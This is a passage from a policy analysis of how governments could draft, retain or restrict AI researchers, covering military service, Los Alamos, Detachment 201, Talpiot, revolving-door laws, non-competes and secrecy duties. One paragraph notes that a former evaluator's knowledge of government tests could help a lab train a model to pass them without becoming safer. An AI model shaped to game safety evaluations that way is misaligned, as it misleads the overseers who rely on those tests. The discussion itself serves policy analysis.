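The draft might also miss many foreign researchers at US labs. Current law exempts men on temporary work or study visas for as long as they keep that status. Permanent residents have to register and could be drafted, but they could not get a full security clearance. Treaties let nationals of some countries claim exemption, but those who do generally lose the chance to become US citizens. Congress could change the visa rule, but that might lead researchers to go home before the first call-up.

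Some draftees would refuse on grounds of conscience. US law exempts people who oppose all war, but requires them to do civilian work instead. It does not exempt those who object only to a particular war, as the Supreme Court confirmed in *Gillette v. United States* (1971). A researcher who would help defend military networks but would not build autonomous weapons would probably not be exempt.

Lower courts accepted the doctor draft, and the *Selective Draft Law Cases* treat conscription as part of Congress's power to raise armies. That reasoning supports drafting researchers to work as soldiers on a military system. It would give much less support to a law that drafted people and then lent them to a private lab to finish a commercial model, because the government would be using the army mainly to get around the ban on involuntary servitude.

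### Soldiers and civilians at Los Alamos

General Leslie Groves, the Army engineer who ran the Manhattan Project, originally wanted the scientists at its Los Alamos laboratory in uniform. J. Robert Oppenheimer, his choice for director, agreed at first. He expected to become a lieutenant colonel and took the Army's medical examination, which found him underweight.

The physicists Oppenheimer was trying to recruit objected to taking military rank, above all Isidor Rabi and Robert Bacher. Both worked at the Radiation Laboratory in Massachusetts, where civilian scientists were developing radar for the armed forces. They argued that rank would hinder scientific debate, because a junior officer could hardly tell a senior one that his calculation was wrong. They also feared that a laboratory under military command would lose its independence and struggle to recruit.

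Groves compromised in February 1943, when he and the science administrator James Conant signed a letter providing for a civilian laboratory during the early research. The scientists would become officers when the dangerous large-scale work began, but no earlier than January 1944. Bacher accepted a post on the understanding that he would resign the day the Army took over. The scientists never became officers, and the University of California employed them throughout the war.

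The Army could have conscripted many of the younger American scientists, because Congress had made men up to 44 liable for the wartime draft. It could not so easily have conscripted the foreign scientists. Groves also needed Oppenheimer to persuade the best people to move to a remote desert site, so even those liable for the draft were able to bargain.

The Army treated junior technical staff differently, and from 1943 it assigned soldiers with scientific or engineering training to a unit called the Special Engineer Detachment. Many were draftees, including some who were already working on the project when they were called up. About 1,800 were serving at Los Alamos by 1945. They machined parts, ran calculations and built electronics, often beside civilians who did similar work for several times the pay. At first they had to get up early for drill after working late in the laboratory. Senior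 scientists complained, and a new commander relaxed the routine in 1944.

The detachment kept people at the laboratory whom the Army might otherwise have sent overseas, but it did not ensure their loyalty. The machinist David Greenglass and the physicist Theodore Hall both served in it and passed information about the bomb to the Soviet Union.

Among the civilians, Edward Condon, Oppenheimer's deputy, left after about six weeks in 1943, mainly because of disagreements over security rules. Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist who had come with the British team, had joined because he feared that Germany would build a bomb first. He asked to go home when he learned late in 1944 that the Germans had abandoned their effort, and he left that December.

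By Rotblat's later account, the laboratory's security officers had a file accusing him of planning to pass secrets to the Soviet Union. He showed that much of it was false. They let him return to Britain on condition that he did not tell his colleagues why he was leaving, so he said he was worried about his wife in Poland. A box of his papers disappeared on the journey. Even in the middle of a world war, the authorities did not force him to stay.

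### Detachment 201

The US Army has made officers of technology executives who already have the expertise it wants. In June 2025 it commissioned four as lieutenant colonels in a new reserve unit, Detachment 201: Shyam Sankar of Palantir, Andrew Bosworth of Meta, Kevin Weil of OpenAI, and Bob McGrew, a former OpenAI research chief who was advising another AI company, Thinking Machines Lab. Three more joined in June 2026, including Serkan Piantino, a co-founder of Facebook's AI research group.

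Members of the second group signed eight-year reserve contracts and must serve at least 112 hours a year, according to Task & Purpose's *Army commissions 3 more tech executives as Navy plans to follow suit* (2026). That is fourteen eight-hour days a year. They keep their civilian jobs. An officer of this rank would earn roughly $10,000 a year for part-time service, according to an estimate in Military.com's *Tech Executives Commissioned as Senior Army Officers Won't Recuse Themselves* (2025). Sankar sold Palantir stock worth $367.9 million in 2024 and has promised to give his Army pay to charity.

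The contract could still matter in an emergency. The U.S. Army's *Direct Commission Program* tells applicants that service can include activation and deployment in a crisis. Under his emergency powers, the president could order these executives to full-time duty for up to 24 months, and stop-loss could extend a contract that expired during that time. Detachment 201 is therefore the clearest case of the US government holding a legal claim on the time of people from leading AI companies. There is no sign that the Army designed it for that purpose, and seven executives would be a very small workforce.

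Critics objected to the arrangement because several members' companies sell to the Pentagon. Military.com reported in 2025 that the first four members would not withdraw from their companies' business with the Pentagon, and found almost no systematic oversight of possible conflicts of interest. An Army spokesman said only that the four would not make purchasing decisions.

By June 2026 the Army was describing much stricter rules. According to DefenseScoop's *Army commissions 3 more tech executives into Detachment 201* (2026), members must file confidential financial disclosures and stay out of any matter that affects their financial interests. Lawyers review each task, and members may not help choose suppliers. These restrictions limit how much the Army can use their expertise. Its chief technology officer, Alex Miller, said that Sankar could not deal with AI programmes in his reserve role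 and had instead helped with managing talent. The Army credits the first group with contributions to munitions supply chains, autonomous systems and counter-drone technology, but has published few details that would let outsiders judge them.

Detachment 201 is not accepting applications. The two Army leaders who swore in its members have left their posts. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth removed General Randy George in April 2026, and Army Secretary Dan Driscoll resigned around the start of September, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Lawmakers ask Army to explain* (2026). The Army is also commissioning younger technologists, with about three to five years' experience, as lieutenants and captains. Task & Purpose's *The Army hopes to lure civilian tech workers* reports that they will mostly join operational units. An ordinary service obligation would bind them more tightly than it binds an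 executive who owes two or three weeks a year, but few of them are likely to have trained a frontier model.

### What became of the "AI Force"

On 19 September 2026, Trump announced: "I am forming the AI Force, much like I did [the] Space Force," as Klippenstein (2026) reported in *Trump Announces New “AI Force”*. The comparison suggested a new branch of the armed forces, whose members could face all the obligations described above. But Trump gave few details of its mission or authority, according to Graham (2026), in *Trump wants an ‘AI Force.’ What would that actually look like?*

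A new military branch would need legislation. Congress created the Space Force in December 2019, and most of its first members were Air Force staff who already worked on space and volunteered to transfer. The US armed forces have no comparable group of frontier AI researchers, so an AI Force would have to recruit researchers from the labs or train its own.

About two weeks later, Trump named Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, to lead a "Super Intelligence Force", a task force of officials. Its other leaders include Scott Kupor of OPM and the Pentagon's chief technology officer, Emil Michael. According to Cybernews' *Trump announces “Super Intelligence Force” to ensure America dominates in AI*, it has 120 days to report on the risks and opportunities of AI and recommend federal action. It places no service obligation on researchers, and nothing in the published accounts gives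 it power to enlist anyone. Trump does not appear to have said whether it replaces the AI Force, so a military branch remains possible.

### Israel's Talpiot programme

Israel has had a military route for scientists since 1979. Talpiot, which two Hebrew University professors proposed after the 1973 war, selects roughly 50 school-leavers a year from thousands of candidates. They spend about three years studying subjects such as physics, mathematics and computer science while training as soldiers. They then serve about six more years, mostly in military research and development, for a total of around nine years, compared with a little under three for most male conscripts.

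Talpiot is voluntary, but most of its recruits would otherwise have to serve in another unit. They are therefore choosing whether to serve about six additional years in return for a degree, challenging technical work and a prestigious network. For an American 18-year-old, who has no compulsory service, the whole commitment would be additional, so the United States would have to offer more to get the same number of years.

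Talpiot graduates can usually leave the military in their late twenties, and many then join or found technology companies. Israel therefore gets several years of technical work from them before companies can hire them. If another government admitted its first class in 2027 on the same terms, its graduates would start research work in about 2030 and could leave in about 2036.

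## Can former government staff be barred from AI companies?

In the United States, an AI lab can usually hire a government researcher the day after she leaves, because US law contains very few job bans, which stop former officials from working for particular employers. Post-employment restrictions, which most countries have, can also be activity bans. These let a former official take the job but forbid certain tasks in it, such as lobbying former colleagues.

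The main federal statute on employment after government service leaves former employees free to accept a job with any employer, as the Office of Government Ethics explained in *OGE Issues Plain Language Discussion for Agency Ethics Officials* (2016).

### What US law would forbid an evaluator

Suppose the researcher from the earlier examples spends two years at the US testing institute, earning $190,000 a year, and leads its evaluation of a lab's newest model. She then joins that lab for $2 million a year.

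| US rule | What it forbids | Effect on her |
|---|---|---|
| Section 207 of Title 18 | Contacting officials for a new employer to influence certain matters | She can take the job but cannot argue with the institute about the evaluation she led |
| Section 2104 of Title 41 | Taking pay from a contractor for a year after certain roles in large contracts | Usually none, because safety testing is not procurement |
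| Section 3073a of Title 50 | Security-related work for foreign governments after a sensitive intelligence post | None, because she is joining a private American company |
| Rule for senior bank examiners | Taking pay for a year from a bank one examined | None, because it covers only banking |

Section 207 of the U.S. Code's criminal title, *Restrictions on former officers, employees, and elected officials*, covers nearly all executive-branch staff. A former employee may never contact federal officials on someone else's behalf to influence a "particular matter" in which she took part personally and substantially. The matter must have involved specific parties, as a contract with one company does. For two years, the ban also covers matters of this kind that were pending under her official responsibility in her last year in government, even if she did not work on them.

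The ban would probably cover the evaluation she led, because it concerned one company's model. She could not write to the institute to argue that its findings were too harsh, but she could draft the letter for a colleague to sign, because the ban covers contact with officials and not help behind the scenes. It is doubtful whether the ban would extend to the lab's next model, because an evaluation of a different system is arguably a new matter. She might then be free to negotiate the terms of that evaluation with the people she used to manage.

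Senior officials may not lobby their former agency on any subject for a year after leaving. This rule mainly covers people whose basic pay, before any supplement for expensive cities, is at least 86.5% of a rate for senior appointees, or just under $200,000. It would cover a researcher on critical-position pay of $250,000 but not one paid $190,000. The ethics office can exempt a post if the rule would make the post unduly hard to fill and the exemption would not create a risk of improper influence.

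Technical staff can also use an exception to these bans for messages sent solely to supply scientific or technological information under procedures the agency accepts. A former evaluator could therefore explain to the institute how the lab's new model works. It will often be hard to tell such an explanation from an argument that the model is safe.

The procurement rule is an actual job ban, but it covers few people. The U.S. Code's *Prohibition on former official's acceptance of compensation from contractor* bars some officials from taking pay from a contractor for a year after they managed, or helped to award, a contract worth more than $10 million. If an agency bought $50 million of access to a lab's models, the head of the technical evaluation team could not join the winning lab for a year, though ordinary members of the team generally could. The head could still join a division that made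 quite different products, but this exception is more useful at a conglomerate such as Alphabet than at OpenAI.

If she broke this rule and the lab paid her $2 million during the banned year, she could owe $50,000 plus twice her pay, or $4.05 million. The lab could owe $500,000 plus twice her pay, or $4.5 million. Inflation adjustments have raised both fixed amounts. Penalties this large would deter a lab far more than the repayment bonds that agencies use now.

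The rule for intelligence staff restricts work for foreign employers. Congress tightened it in 2022, the year after three former US intelligence and military personnel admitted helping the United Arab Emirates with hacking operations. Section 3073a applies to people, including contractors, whose posts gave them access to exceptionally sensitive material. For 30 months after leaving such a post, they may not do work related to national security, intelligence, the military or internal security for a foreign government or a company it controls or largely finances. The ban is permanent for China, Russia, North Korea, Iran, Cuba and Syria. Agency heads can waive it for up to five years at a time, and a wilful breach is punishable by up to five years in prison.

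A researcher at the National Security Agency could still join OpenAI, or a private company in London, the day after she resigned. The section would not stop her from building a consumer chatbot for a Chinese company without state control or major state funding, although secrecy and export-control laws would restrict what she could share there. The testing institute is outside the intelligence community, so the section does not normally apply to its staff.

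### The rule for bank examiners

Banking offers a better precedent for AI evaluators. US law mostly restricts former officials' lobbying and similar contacts rather than the jobs they can take, with exceptions for procurement officials and bank examiners, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Post-Employment, “Revolving Door,” Laws* (2012). Congress passed the examiner rule in 2004, after Senate investigators found that the federal examiner in charge of Riggs Bank in Washington had advised against formal action over its weak money-laundering controls and then joined the bank as an executive.

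For one year after leaving her agency, a senior examiner may not take pay from a bank she examined. If she does, the regulator must seek an order to remove her from the job, under the Federal Register's *One-Year Post-Employment Restrictions for Senior Examiners* (2005). The ban applies only if she had continuing, broad and lead responsibility for a particular bank for at least two of her last twelve months at the agency, according to the Code of Federal Regulations' *One-year post-employment restriction*.

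Congress could not simply copy this definition for AI. A bank examiner may spend most of her time on one institution, while a model evaluator typically runs short tests on systems from several companies and may not have continuing responsibility for any of them. But a rule covering everyone who had tested a lab's models would be too broad. There are few leading labs, and an evaluator who had tested models from all of them could not work for any of them for a year. A bank examiner barred from the banks she had examined could still work at thousands of others.

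### How European governments vet the next job

Several European governments review an official's new job before it starts, and can restrict it, for example with a lobbying ban, or refuse it. In Britain, the *Business Appointment Rules for Crown Servants* apply to civil servants of every grade for up to two years after they leave. A committee known as Acoba advised on the most senior cases until it closed on 13 October 2025. The Civil Service Commission now advises on officials at director general level and above. Departments decide the vast majority of cases themselves, according to the Commission's *Advising on exits* (2025).

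An evaluator at the AI Security Institute would therefore apply to the department that runs it. Officials there could make her wait before starting at a lab, or tell her not to deal with the government on its behalf. They could do little to punish her if she ignored these conditions, because no statute makes a breach an offence. To stop her, the department would have to enforce her employment contract in court. In July 2026 the Ethics and Integrity Commission, a new standards watchdog, urged the Cabinet Office to consider sanctions (Civil Service World, *Cabinet Office “should explore sanctions” for breaches of Business Appointment Rules*, 2026). The Civil Service Commission had begun its own consultation on changing the rules a month earlier.

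The government has announced one financial sanction. Former ministers who seriously breach the rules will be asked to repay their severance, according to Civil Service World's *Civil Service Commission to take on post-government jobs function from mid-September*. This would not help with researchers, because those who resign to join a lab do not normally receive severance.

EU institutions have a clearer power to block former staff from taking a job. Under Article 16 of the EU Staff Regulations, former officials must report any job they plan to take within two years of leaving. If the job relates to their work in their last three years and could conflict with the institution's legitimate interests, the institution can forbid it or impose conditions. If the institution doesn't reply within 30 working days, the job is treated as approved. The same rules apply to contract agents, such as the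 AI Office's technical specialists.

Institutions have been reluctant to use this power. In 2020 the European Ombudsman, who investigates poor administration in EU bodies, found that the European Banking Authority should have forbidden its executive director to become head of a financial lobby group. The authority had allowed the move with conditions. An AI Office specialist who wanted to join OpenAI might also be allowed to do so with conditions, especially if the Commission feared that a refusal would discourage others from applying to work there.

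In France, it is a crime for an official, within three years of leaving, to work for a private company that she supervised, made contracts with or gave formal advice about. The maximum penalty is three years in prison and a fine of €200,000, which a court can raise to twice the proceeds of the offence. An independent body, the High Authority for Transparency in Public Life, vets moves from the most senior posts, and other officials usually apply to their own administration. An evaluator whose job was to monitor a particular lab would risk prosecution for joining it, but someone who did general safety research for the same agency probably would not.

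The High Authority also vets former ministers. In 2022 it opposed Cédric O, a former digital minister, joining the board of the IT company Atos. The following year he became a founding adviser to Mistral AI, France's best-known lab. Vetting one job at a time can therefore keep a person out of one company while leaving the rest of the industry open.

### South Korea's limits on joining foreign rivals

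South Korea has rules to keep technical skill from foreign competitors, and they cover people who have never worked for the state. A 2022 law on strategic high-tech industries lets companies and research bodies with designated technologies have key staff classed as specialists. The employer can then sign a contract with each specialist that restricts moves to foreign competitors for a period after she leaves. The first fields the government chose included computer chips, displays and batteries, so an engineer who designs memory for AI chips is a more obvious candidate than a researcher who trains language models.

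Enforcing such contracts in court takes employers time. An engineer at the chip company SK hynix had worked on high-bandwidth memory, a component of most advanced AI processors. He left in July 2022 under an ordinary two-year non-compete and later joined Micron, an American rival. In February 2024, about nineteen months into the two-year term, a Seoul court ordered him to stop working for Micron until July and set a penalty of 10 million won (about $7,500) for each day he disobeyed.

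A separate ethics rule bars Korean officials above certain ranks from joining companies closely connected with their recent duties for three years, unless an ethics committee approves. A government that wanted both impartial evaluators and protection against foreign recruitment could combine this rule with the one for specialists. Each would need its own legal basis, because the ethics rule depends on a person's work for the state and the specialist rule on their knowledge.

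### Could a government write its own non-compete?

An agency might try to put a ban on joining AI companies in an evaluator's contract. In England, the doctrine of restraint of trade makes such a clause void unless it protects a legitimate interest and goes no further than reasonably necessary. In *Herbert Morris v Saxelby* (1916), the House of Lords refused to enforce an engineer's promise not to work for any competing maker of lifting machinery in the United Kingdom for seven years. It held that an employer has a legitimate interest in protecting its trade secrets and its connections with customers, but not in preventing a former employee from using his own skill and general knowledge.

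This is a serious obstacle for a government that wants to keep tacit knowledge away from industry, because much of that knowledge is personal skill. The government would do better to justify a ban by the need to protect its confidential test methods and the impartiality of its evaluations. An English court might well enforce a six-month ban on an evaluator joining a lab whose models they had recently tested, but it would be much less likely to enforce a three-year ban on working for any lab. Parliament could authorise a longer ban by statute, subject to human-rights law.

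Most US states also judge non-competes by whether they are reasonable, but California does not. Under section 16600 of its Business and Professions Code, a contract is void to the extent that it stops someone from practising a lawful profession or business. In *Edwards v. Arthur Andersen* (2008), the California Supreme Court held that even a narrow restraint was void, in this case a clause that stopped an accountant from serving certain clients for up to 18 months after he left. Since 2024, California law has also declared such clauses unenforceable wherever and whenever the employee signed them.

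Congress could override section 16600, because federal law prevails over conflicting state law. If Congress barred former evaluators from joining labs they had tested, California law could not protect them. Without such a statute, an agency would have a weaker basis for imposing a non-compete. Section 16600 would not automatically void the non-compete, because federal law governs the US government's own contracts. But federal employees are appointed on terms set by statutes and regulations, and no statute appears to give agencies a general power to add a non-compete. A contractor in California would be even more restricted, because section 16600 would apply to its staff.

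The Federal Trade Commission's failed non-compete rule has little bearing on whether former government staff can be barred from AI companies, because it was aimed at private employers and would not have stopped Congress from restricting former officials. The rule, issued in April 2024, would have banned most non-competes nationwide. A federal judge in Texas set it aside that August, before it took effect, and the commission abandoned its appeal in September 2025. Private non-competes are still governed mostly by state law, which varies widely. Florida, for example, passed a law in 2025 that lets companies impose restrictions of up to four years on some highly paid staff.

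### Constitutional limits on a job ban

A short job ban enacted by Congress would probably survive a constitutional challenge. In *Conn v. Gabbert* (1999), the Supreme Court said that the constitutional freedom to follow an occupation protects against a complete ban, not a brief interruption. In *Forti v. New York State Ethics Commission* (1990), New York's highest court upheld a two-year ban on former state employees appearing before their old agencies, even for people who had entered state service before the ban existed.

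A ban on lobbying raises a different problem because lobbying is speech. In 2010 a federal court in Ohio held that the state could not bar former legislators from lobbying for a year after they left office. The Supreme Court had already struck down, on free-speech grounds, a ban on paying ordinary federal employees for speeches and articles in *United States v. National Treasury Employees Union* (1995). Congress might therefore find it easier to defend a one-year ban on working at a lab than a sweeping ban on speaking on a lab's behalf, even though the job ban would harm an evaluator's career far more.

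Longer bans, or bans aimed at particular people, would be riskier. A former evaluator barred from every frontier lab for five years might argue that the government had ended her career in her field. If the ban left her little choice but to return to government work, she could also invoke the Thirteenth Amendment. Congress could not bar researchers by name to punish them for their views or past associations. In *United States v. Brown* (1965), the Supreme Court struck down a law because it barred Communist Party members from union office.

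### What it would cost to pay people to wait

Google DeepMind reportedly uses a gentler method in Britain, where some staff must wait six months, or in fewer cases up to a year, before joining a competitor, according to Al-Sibai's *Google Is Allegedly Paying Top AI Researchers to Just Sit Around*. Chang and Hsiao's *DeepMind introduces non-compete clause for certain UK employees amid AI talent competition* reports that the longer restriction applies to senior researchers and that staff receive their full salary throughout. This resembles garden leave, in which a departing employee is paid but may not work for anyone else. Both accounts rely largely on Business Insider, and neither includes the contracts. Google says it uses the clauses selectively, to protect sensitive projects.

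Paying researchers while they are barred from a new job does not remove the main drawback for them, which is that employers may not want to wait. One former DeepMind employee asked who would want to hire someone who could not start for a year, and called that "forever in AI". Nando de Freitas, a former DeepMind director who now works at Microsoft, urged people not to sign contracts with these restrictions. Researchers would probably also lose some income, because a full salary need not include shares.

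British law still allows non-compete clauses if they are reasonable. In 2023 the previous government proposed limiting them to three months, but never legislated. Its successor published a paper in November 2025 with options ranging from a time limit to a complete ban, and took comments until February 2026. The law does not appear to have changed since. The 2023 plan would not have restricted garden leave, so a similar reform would still allow an employer to keep a departing researcher on the payroll through a long notice period.

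US agencies could not easily copy this arrangement. A federal employee can resign at any time, so she could end her garden leave by giving up the rest of her pay. On $190,000 a year, six months of leave would be worth $95,000, which a lab could replace with a small signing bonus. To keep her from joining a lab early, Congress would have to create an enforceable ban or authorise a much larger payment.

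Suppose the government compensated leavers at the rate a lab would have paid them. If 100 people left and each received $2 million for one year, the cost would be:

100 × $2 million = $200 million

That is about twenty times the US testing institute's annual budget and two and a half times its British counterpart's. The yearly cost depends on how many people leave. If the institute employed 100 such researchers and each stayed four years, about 25 would leave each year. Paying them all to wait a year would cost $50 million annually, and a six-month wait would cost half as much.

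The government might do better to spend the same $50 million on salaries, which would give each of the 100 researchers an extra $500,000 a year while they were still working. Higher salaries would attract applicants, whereas a large payment on departure would give staff a reason to leave. An agency could limit the expense of departure payments by paying only people who had a firm offer from a lab they had tested. Even then, some would seek offers just to qualify, and the lab would still get the researcher a year later.

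### Moves from government to the labs

Senior people already move from government to AI companies. Elizabeth Kelly, the first director of the US testing institute, joined Anthropic in 2025 within months of leaving. The institute had tested one of Anthropic's models under her leadership. In Britain, Rishi Sunak, who as prime minister had set up the institute that tests frontier models, became an adviser to Anthropic and Microsoft in October 2025. A few days before it closed, Acoba advised him not to lobby the government until two years after he left office.

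The best-documented moves since then involve advisers and security specialists. Dean Ball, who advised the White House on emerging technology in 2025, announced in June 2026 that he was joining OpenAI to lead its Strategic Futures team (Page, 2026, *Two Drinks with. . . The Trump Adviser Headed to OpenAI*). OpenAI has also hired from the CIA, and Anthropic has recruited from US intelligence to watch for threats among its own staff, according to Financial Times reporting relayed in *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* (Constantin, 2026). OpenAI's head of corporate security spent almost 24 years at the FBI, and its board includes Paul Nakasone, a former director of the National Security Agency.

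Many of these people brought the labs knowledge of government or security rather than skill in training models. Some of the moves may serve the public interest, since better security makes it harder for a foreign state to steal a lab's model weights. A job ban would be meant to stop moves such as evaluators leaving the institutes for companies they tested, but there appears to be no public count of how many ordinary evaluators have done this.

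### Capture, leaks and recruitment

Supporters of a job ban worry most that an evaluator who hopes to join a lab will go easy on its models. Section 208 bars her from work involving the lab once she starts negotiating for a job there, but it does not apply while she only privately hopes for one. A one-year ban would delay the reward for leniency, but an evaluator willing to wait could still expect it.

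They also worry about what a departing evaluator knows. She knows which dangerous capabilities the government tests for, how it tries to defeat a model's safeguards and what result would cause alarm. A lab could use that knowledge to train a model to pass the tests without making it safer. She may also have seen unreleased models from the lab's competitors. Her secrecy duties cover much of this, but a breach is hard to detect once she works at the company. A year's delay would give the government time to change its tests, and would make her knowledge of competitors less valuable.

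The argument against a ban is that it would deter the people the government most needs. A researcher who would already lose pay and unvested shares by joining the institute might reasonably refuse if she also had to spend an extra year away from frontier work. Those with the best prospects at the labs would give up the most, so the ban could leave the institute with weaker candidates. The ban would also conflict with Tech Force's offer to help recruits return to industry.

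The Federal Trade Commission used to require former employees to seek clearance before they took part in certain matters for a new employer. It abolished the requirement on 24 September 2026, arguing in its *Rules of Practice* (2026) that the rule had made economists and technologists harder to recruit because other agencies did not impose similar restrictions. The commission also considered the rule redundant and thought it could shield people from prosecution under section 207. A job ban would be much stricter than the clearance rule, so it might deter recruits more, but the commission was describing its own recruitment problems and had several reasons for wanting the change.

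A narrower restriction could partly address each concern. For a year, Congress could bar a former evaluator from helping her new lab prepare for government tests, and could make the lab liable for breaches, as it already does in procurement. She could start work on training or security immediately. Unlike section 207, this restriction would cover help behind the scenes. It would be harder to enforce than a job ban, because an investigator can easily find out where someone works but would need the lab's internal records to learn what she does there. She would also still have the same reason to please a future employer while in government.

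## What do secrecy duties forbid after a person leaves?

A secrecy duty lets a former official take any job but forbids her to disclose protected information in it, so it works as a partial non-compete. How much it restricts her depends on what she learned in government. The researcher from the earlier examples may have seen little classified material if she tested commercial models at the US institute, but if she trained models for an intelligence agency, almost everything she did there could be secret for the rest of her life.

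| What she knows | What makes it secret | Who must keep it secret |
|---|---|---|
| Results of a classified project | An official's decision to classify them | Mainly people who were given access |
| How to design a nuclear weapon | The Atomic Energy Act | Anyone, including people who never worked for the state |
| A lab's unpublished methods | The lab's own precautions | Anyone who learned them in confidence |
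| General skill at training models | Nothing | No one |

### From clearance to lawsuit

In the United States, a researcher may see classified material only if she has a clearance and needs the material for her work. Officials classify information by the harm they could reasonably expect from its disclosure: damage to national security for Confidential, serious damage for Secret and exceptionally grave damage for Top Secret.

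She then signs a non-disclosure agreement, Standard Form 312, in which she promises never to divulge classified information to an unauthorised person, even after she leaves the job. In the version from GSA (2023), the agency that supplies federal forms, she also assigns to the government any "royalties, remunerations, and emoluments" that result from an unauthorised disclosure. The government could argue that this covers part of her salary from a lab, if it could show that the lab had paid her for a secret.

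A researcher who needs access to compartmented intelligence signs a further agreement. It requires her to submit any writing that contains or describes such material, even fiction, to the agency for prepublication review. The Fourth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Maryland, Virginia and nearby states, described the agencies' rules in *Edgar v. Haines* (2021). The CIA, for example, reviews anything meant for the public that mentions intelligence data on a subject about which the author had classified access. A former CIA researcher could therefore need approval to give a conference talk about a training method she used there.

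The CIA aims to finish prepublication review within 30 days and the National Security Agency within 25, but one former CIA officer waited eleven months for a decision on a book. Even a one-month wait would be awkward for a researcher at a lab, because a competitor could publish the same result first.

The government can prosecute a former employee who discloses a secret. Under the Espionage Act, wilfully giving defence information to someone not entitled to it carries up to ten years in prison, and the penalties for helping a foreign government are higher. But prosecutors may have to reveal more secrets to prove their case. For this reason, Mark and Scher (2025) note in *Governing AI R&D*, officials often respond to leaks with internal sanctions. These sanctions work best on current staff. A former employee can lose her clearance, but she may not need one at a commercial lab. The government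 can also sue her, and three cases show what it can obtain.

### What the courts have allowed

Victor Marchetti worked for the CIA from 1955 to 1969 and became an assistant to its deputy director. After resigning, he published a novel about a fictional intelligence agency and offered magazines an article about his own experiences. The government sued to make him submit his writing to the CIA before publishing it. In *United States v. Marchetti* (1972), the Fourth Circuit enforced his secrecy agreement, but only for classified information that was not already public. The court required the CIA to respond to his submissions within 30 days, and Marchetti had to go to court if he disagreed with the response.

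The CIA used this power broadly at first. It ordered 339 deletions from the book Marchetti later wrote, then reduced the number to 168 after negotiating with his lawyers, according to MTSU's *The CIA and the Cult of Intelligence*.

Frank Snepp, another former CIA officer, lost his earnings from a book that the government conceded, for the purposes of the case, contained no classified information. He had agreed in 1968 to submit anything he wrote about the agency, but he published *Decent Interval*, about its work in South Vietnam, without doing so. In *Snepp v. United States* (1980), the U.S. Supreme Court ruled six to three that he must hand over all his profits. He had already received about $60,000 in advances.

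The majority thought no other remedy would work, because nobody could measure the harm in money and a trial over punitive damages might expose the secrets the agreement was meant to protect. Justice John Paul Stevens, dissenting, thought courts should apply the same reasonableness test to Snepp's promise as to a non-compete, and noted that the promise had no time limit. The majority replied that law designed to preserve competition had no bearing on an agreement that helped the CIA director carry out a statutory duty to protect intelligence sources.

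An agency can therefore require lifelong review of a researcher's writing, even though a lifelong ban on working for AI companies would almost certainly fail. The reasoning is strongest for intelligence work. NIST, which runs the testing institute, has no comparable duty to protect intelligence sources, so it would find it harder to justify reviewing everything a former evaluator wrote.

In *Edgar*, five former officials challenged the whole review system as too broad, vague and slow. One of them, the historian Richard Immerman, had appealed cuts to his book and eventually published about 80% of the deleted material. The Fourth Circuit accepted that the rules discouraged people from writing but upheld them because agencies have to look at a wide range of material to find the small part that is secret.

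The Supreme Court declined to hear the case in May 2022, according to the Knight Institute's *Edgar v. Haines*. The Reporters Committee's *Edgar v. Ratcliffe* reports that press groups had urged the Court to take the case, arguing that *Snepp* did not settle whether today's much larger system is lawful. A researcher can still challenge a particular cut, but a challenge to the rules as a whole would be difficult to win.

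### Could Congress make AI research secret from the start?

Under the executive order on classification, officials can classify only information that the government owns, controls or pays someone to produce. They normally can't classify a lab's own research, so a researcher who has never worked for the government usually owes it no duty of secrecy. The government can order an inventor to keep a patent application secret, but a lab can avoid that by not applying for a patent.

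Nuclear research is different because its secrecy rules apply to information whoever produced it. The Atomic Energy Act defines "Restricted Data" as all data on the design, manufacture or use of atomic weapons, on producing the nuclear material they need, or on using that material to generate energy, unless the government has declassified it. Information becomes Restricted Data as soon as it fits this definition, so people call it "born secret". The definition would cover a new bomb design that a physicist worked out at home.

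The best-known test of the born-secret rule came in 1979, when the magazine *The Progressive* planned an article about how a hydrogen bomb works. Its author, Howard Morland, had used unclassified sources and interviews. A federal judge in Wisconsin blocked publication, but the government dropped the case after a newspaper printed a letter with much of the same information. No higher court decided whether the rule was constitutional.

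Mark and Scher treat the Act as a possible model for AI, but conclude that no agency can classify AI research this way unless Congress grants it the authority. It is harder to say whether the First Amendment's protection of free speech would allow such classification.

The government's best argument is that some knowledge is too dangerous to publish, which the judge accepted in the *Progressive* case. It could add that courts sometimes protect commercial speech less than academic speech. The government would find restrictions on model weights easier to defend than restrictions on research papers. Mark and Scher think weights are probably not protected speech, because they instruct a machine rather than communicate ideas between people.

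Researchers would reply that an order against publishing is a prior restraint, which courts presume to be unconstitutional. In the Pentagon Papers case of 1971, the Supreme Court refused to stop newspapers from publishing a secret history of the Vietnam War. Under the standard that Mark and Scher draw from that case, the government must show that publication would surely cause "direct, immediate, and irreparable" damage. The destructive power of a hydrogen bomb was beyond dispute, but Mark and Scher, writing in September 2025, found no comparable demonstration of danger from AI and no clear precedent for restraining speech because of a speculative risk. They also think the First Amendment probably protects training algorithms, since people write and discuss them much like other technical ideas.

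The test is much easier to meet for people who have signed an agreement. In *Marchetti* and *Edgar*, the judges asked only whether the restrictions were reasonable. Congress could therefore secure a good deal of secrecy by offering labs government contracts, computing power or classified data on condition that their staff sign secrecy agreements. It would face the stricter test if it tried to silence a lab that had refused the offer. Prosecuting someone after publication would avoid the rule on prior restraints but not every free-speech objection, and it would come too late to keep the information secret.

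A born-secret law would also restrict researchers' careers more than any agreement described above. Researchers could discuss their own discoveries only with cleared people, so they could not do the same work at an uncleared company or most universities. Foreign researchers without a full clearance might lose access to methods they had invented. The law's scope would be hard to define, because a technique that improves a dangerous model may also improve a translation tool.

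### The British rules

Britain's Official Secrets Act 1989 is strictest for members of the intelligence services. They commit a crime if they disclose anything about security or intelligence that they learned through their work, even if the disclosure does no harm. Ministers can extend this rule to other people by notifying them in writing. For other officials and contractors, prosecutors must generally show that the disclosure was damaging, or likely to be, and that it concerned a protected subject such as defence or international relations. The Act also covers information likely to help someone commit a crime. The maximum sentence is two years.

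An evaluator who told her new lab how the AI Security Institute scores its models might not commit an offence under the Act, unless the tests supported the work of the intelligence services. She would be at much greater risk if she published a reliable way to make a model help with a biological attack. In either case, the government could sue her for breach of confidence.

The government can also claim profits in exceptional cases. George Blake, a British intelligence officer who had spied for the Soviet Union, escaped from prison in 1966 and fled to Moscow. He later wrote an autobiography, and his publisher agreed to pay him £150,000 for it. In *Attorney General v Blake* (2000), the House of Lords awarded the government the roughly £90,000 that the publisher still owed him, because he had promised in 1944 not to publish official information. It did so although the information in the book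 was no longer confidential when he published it.

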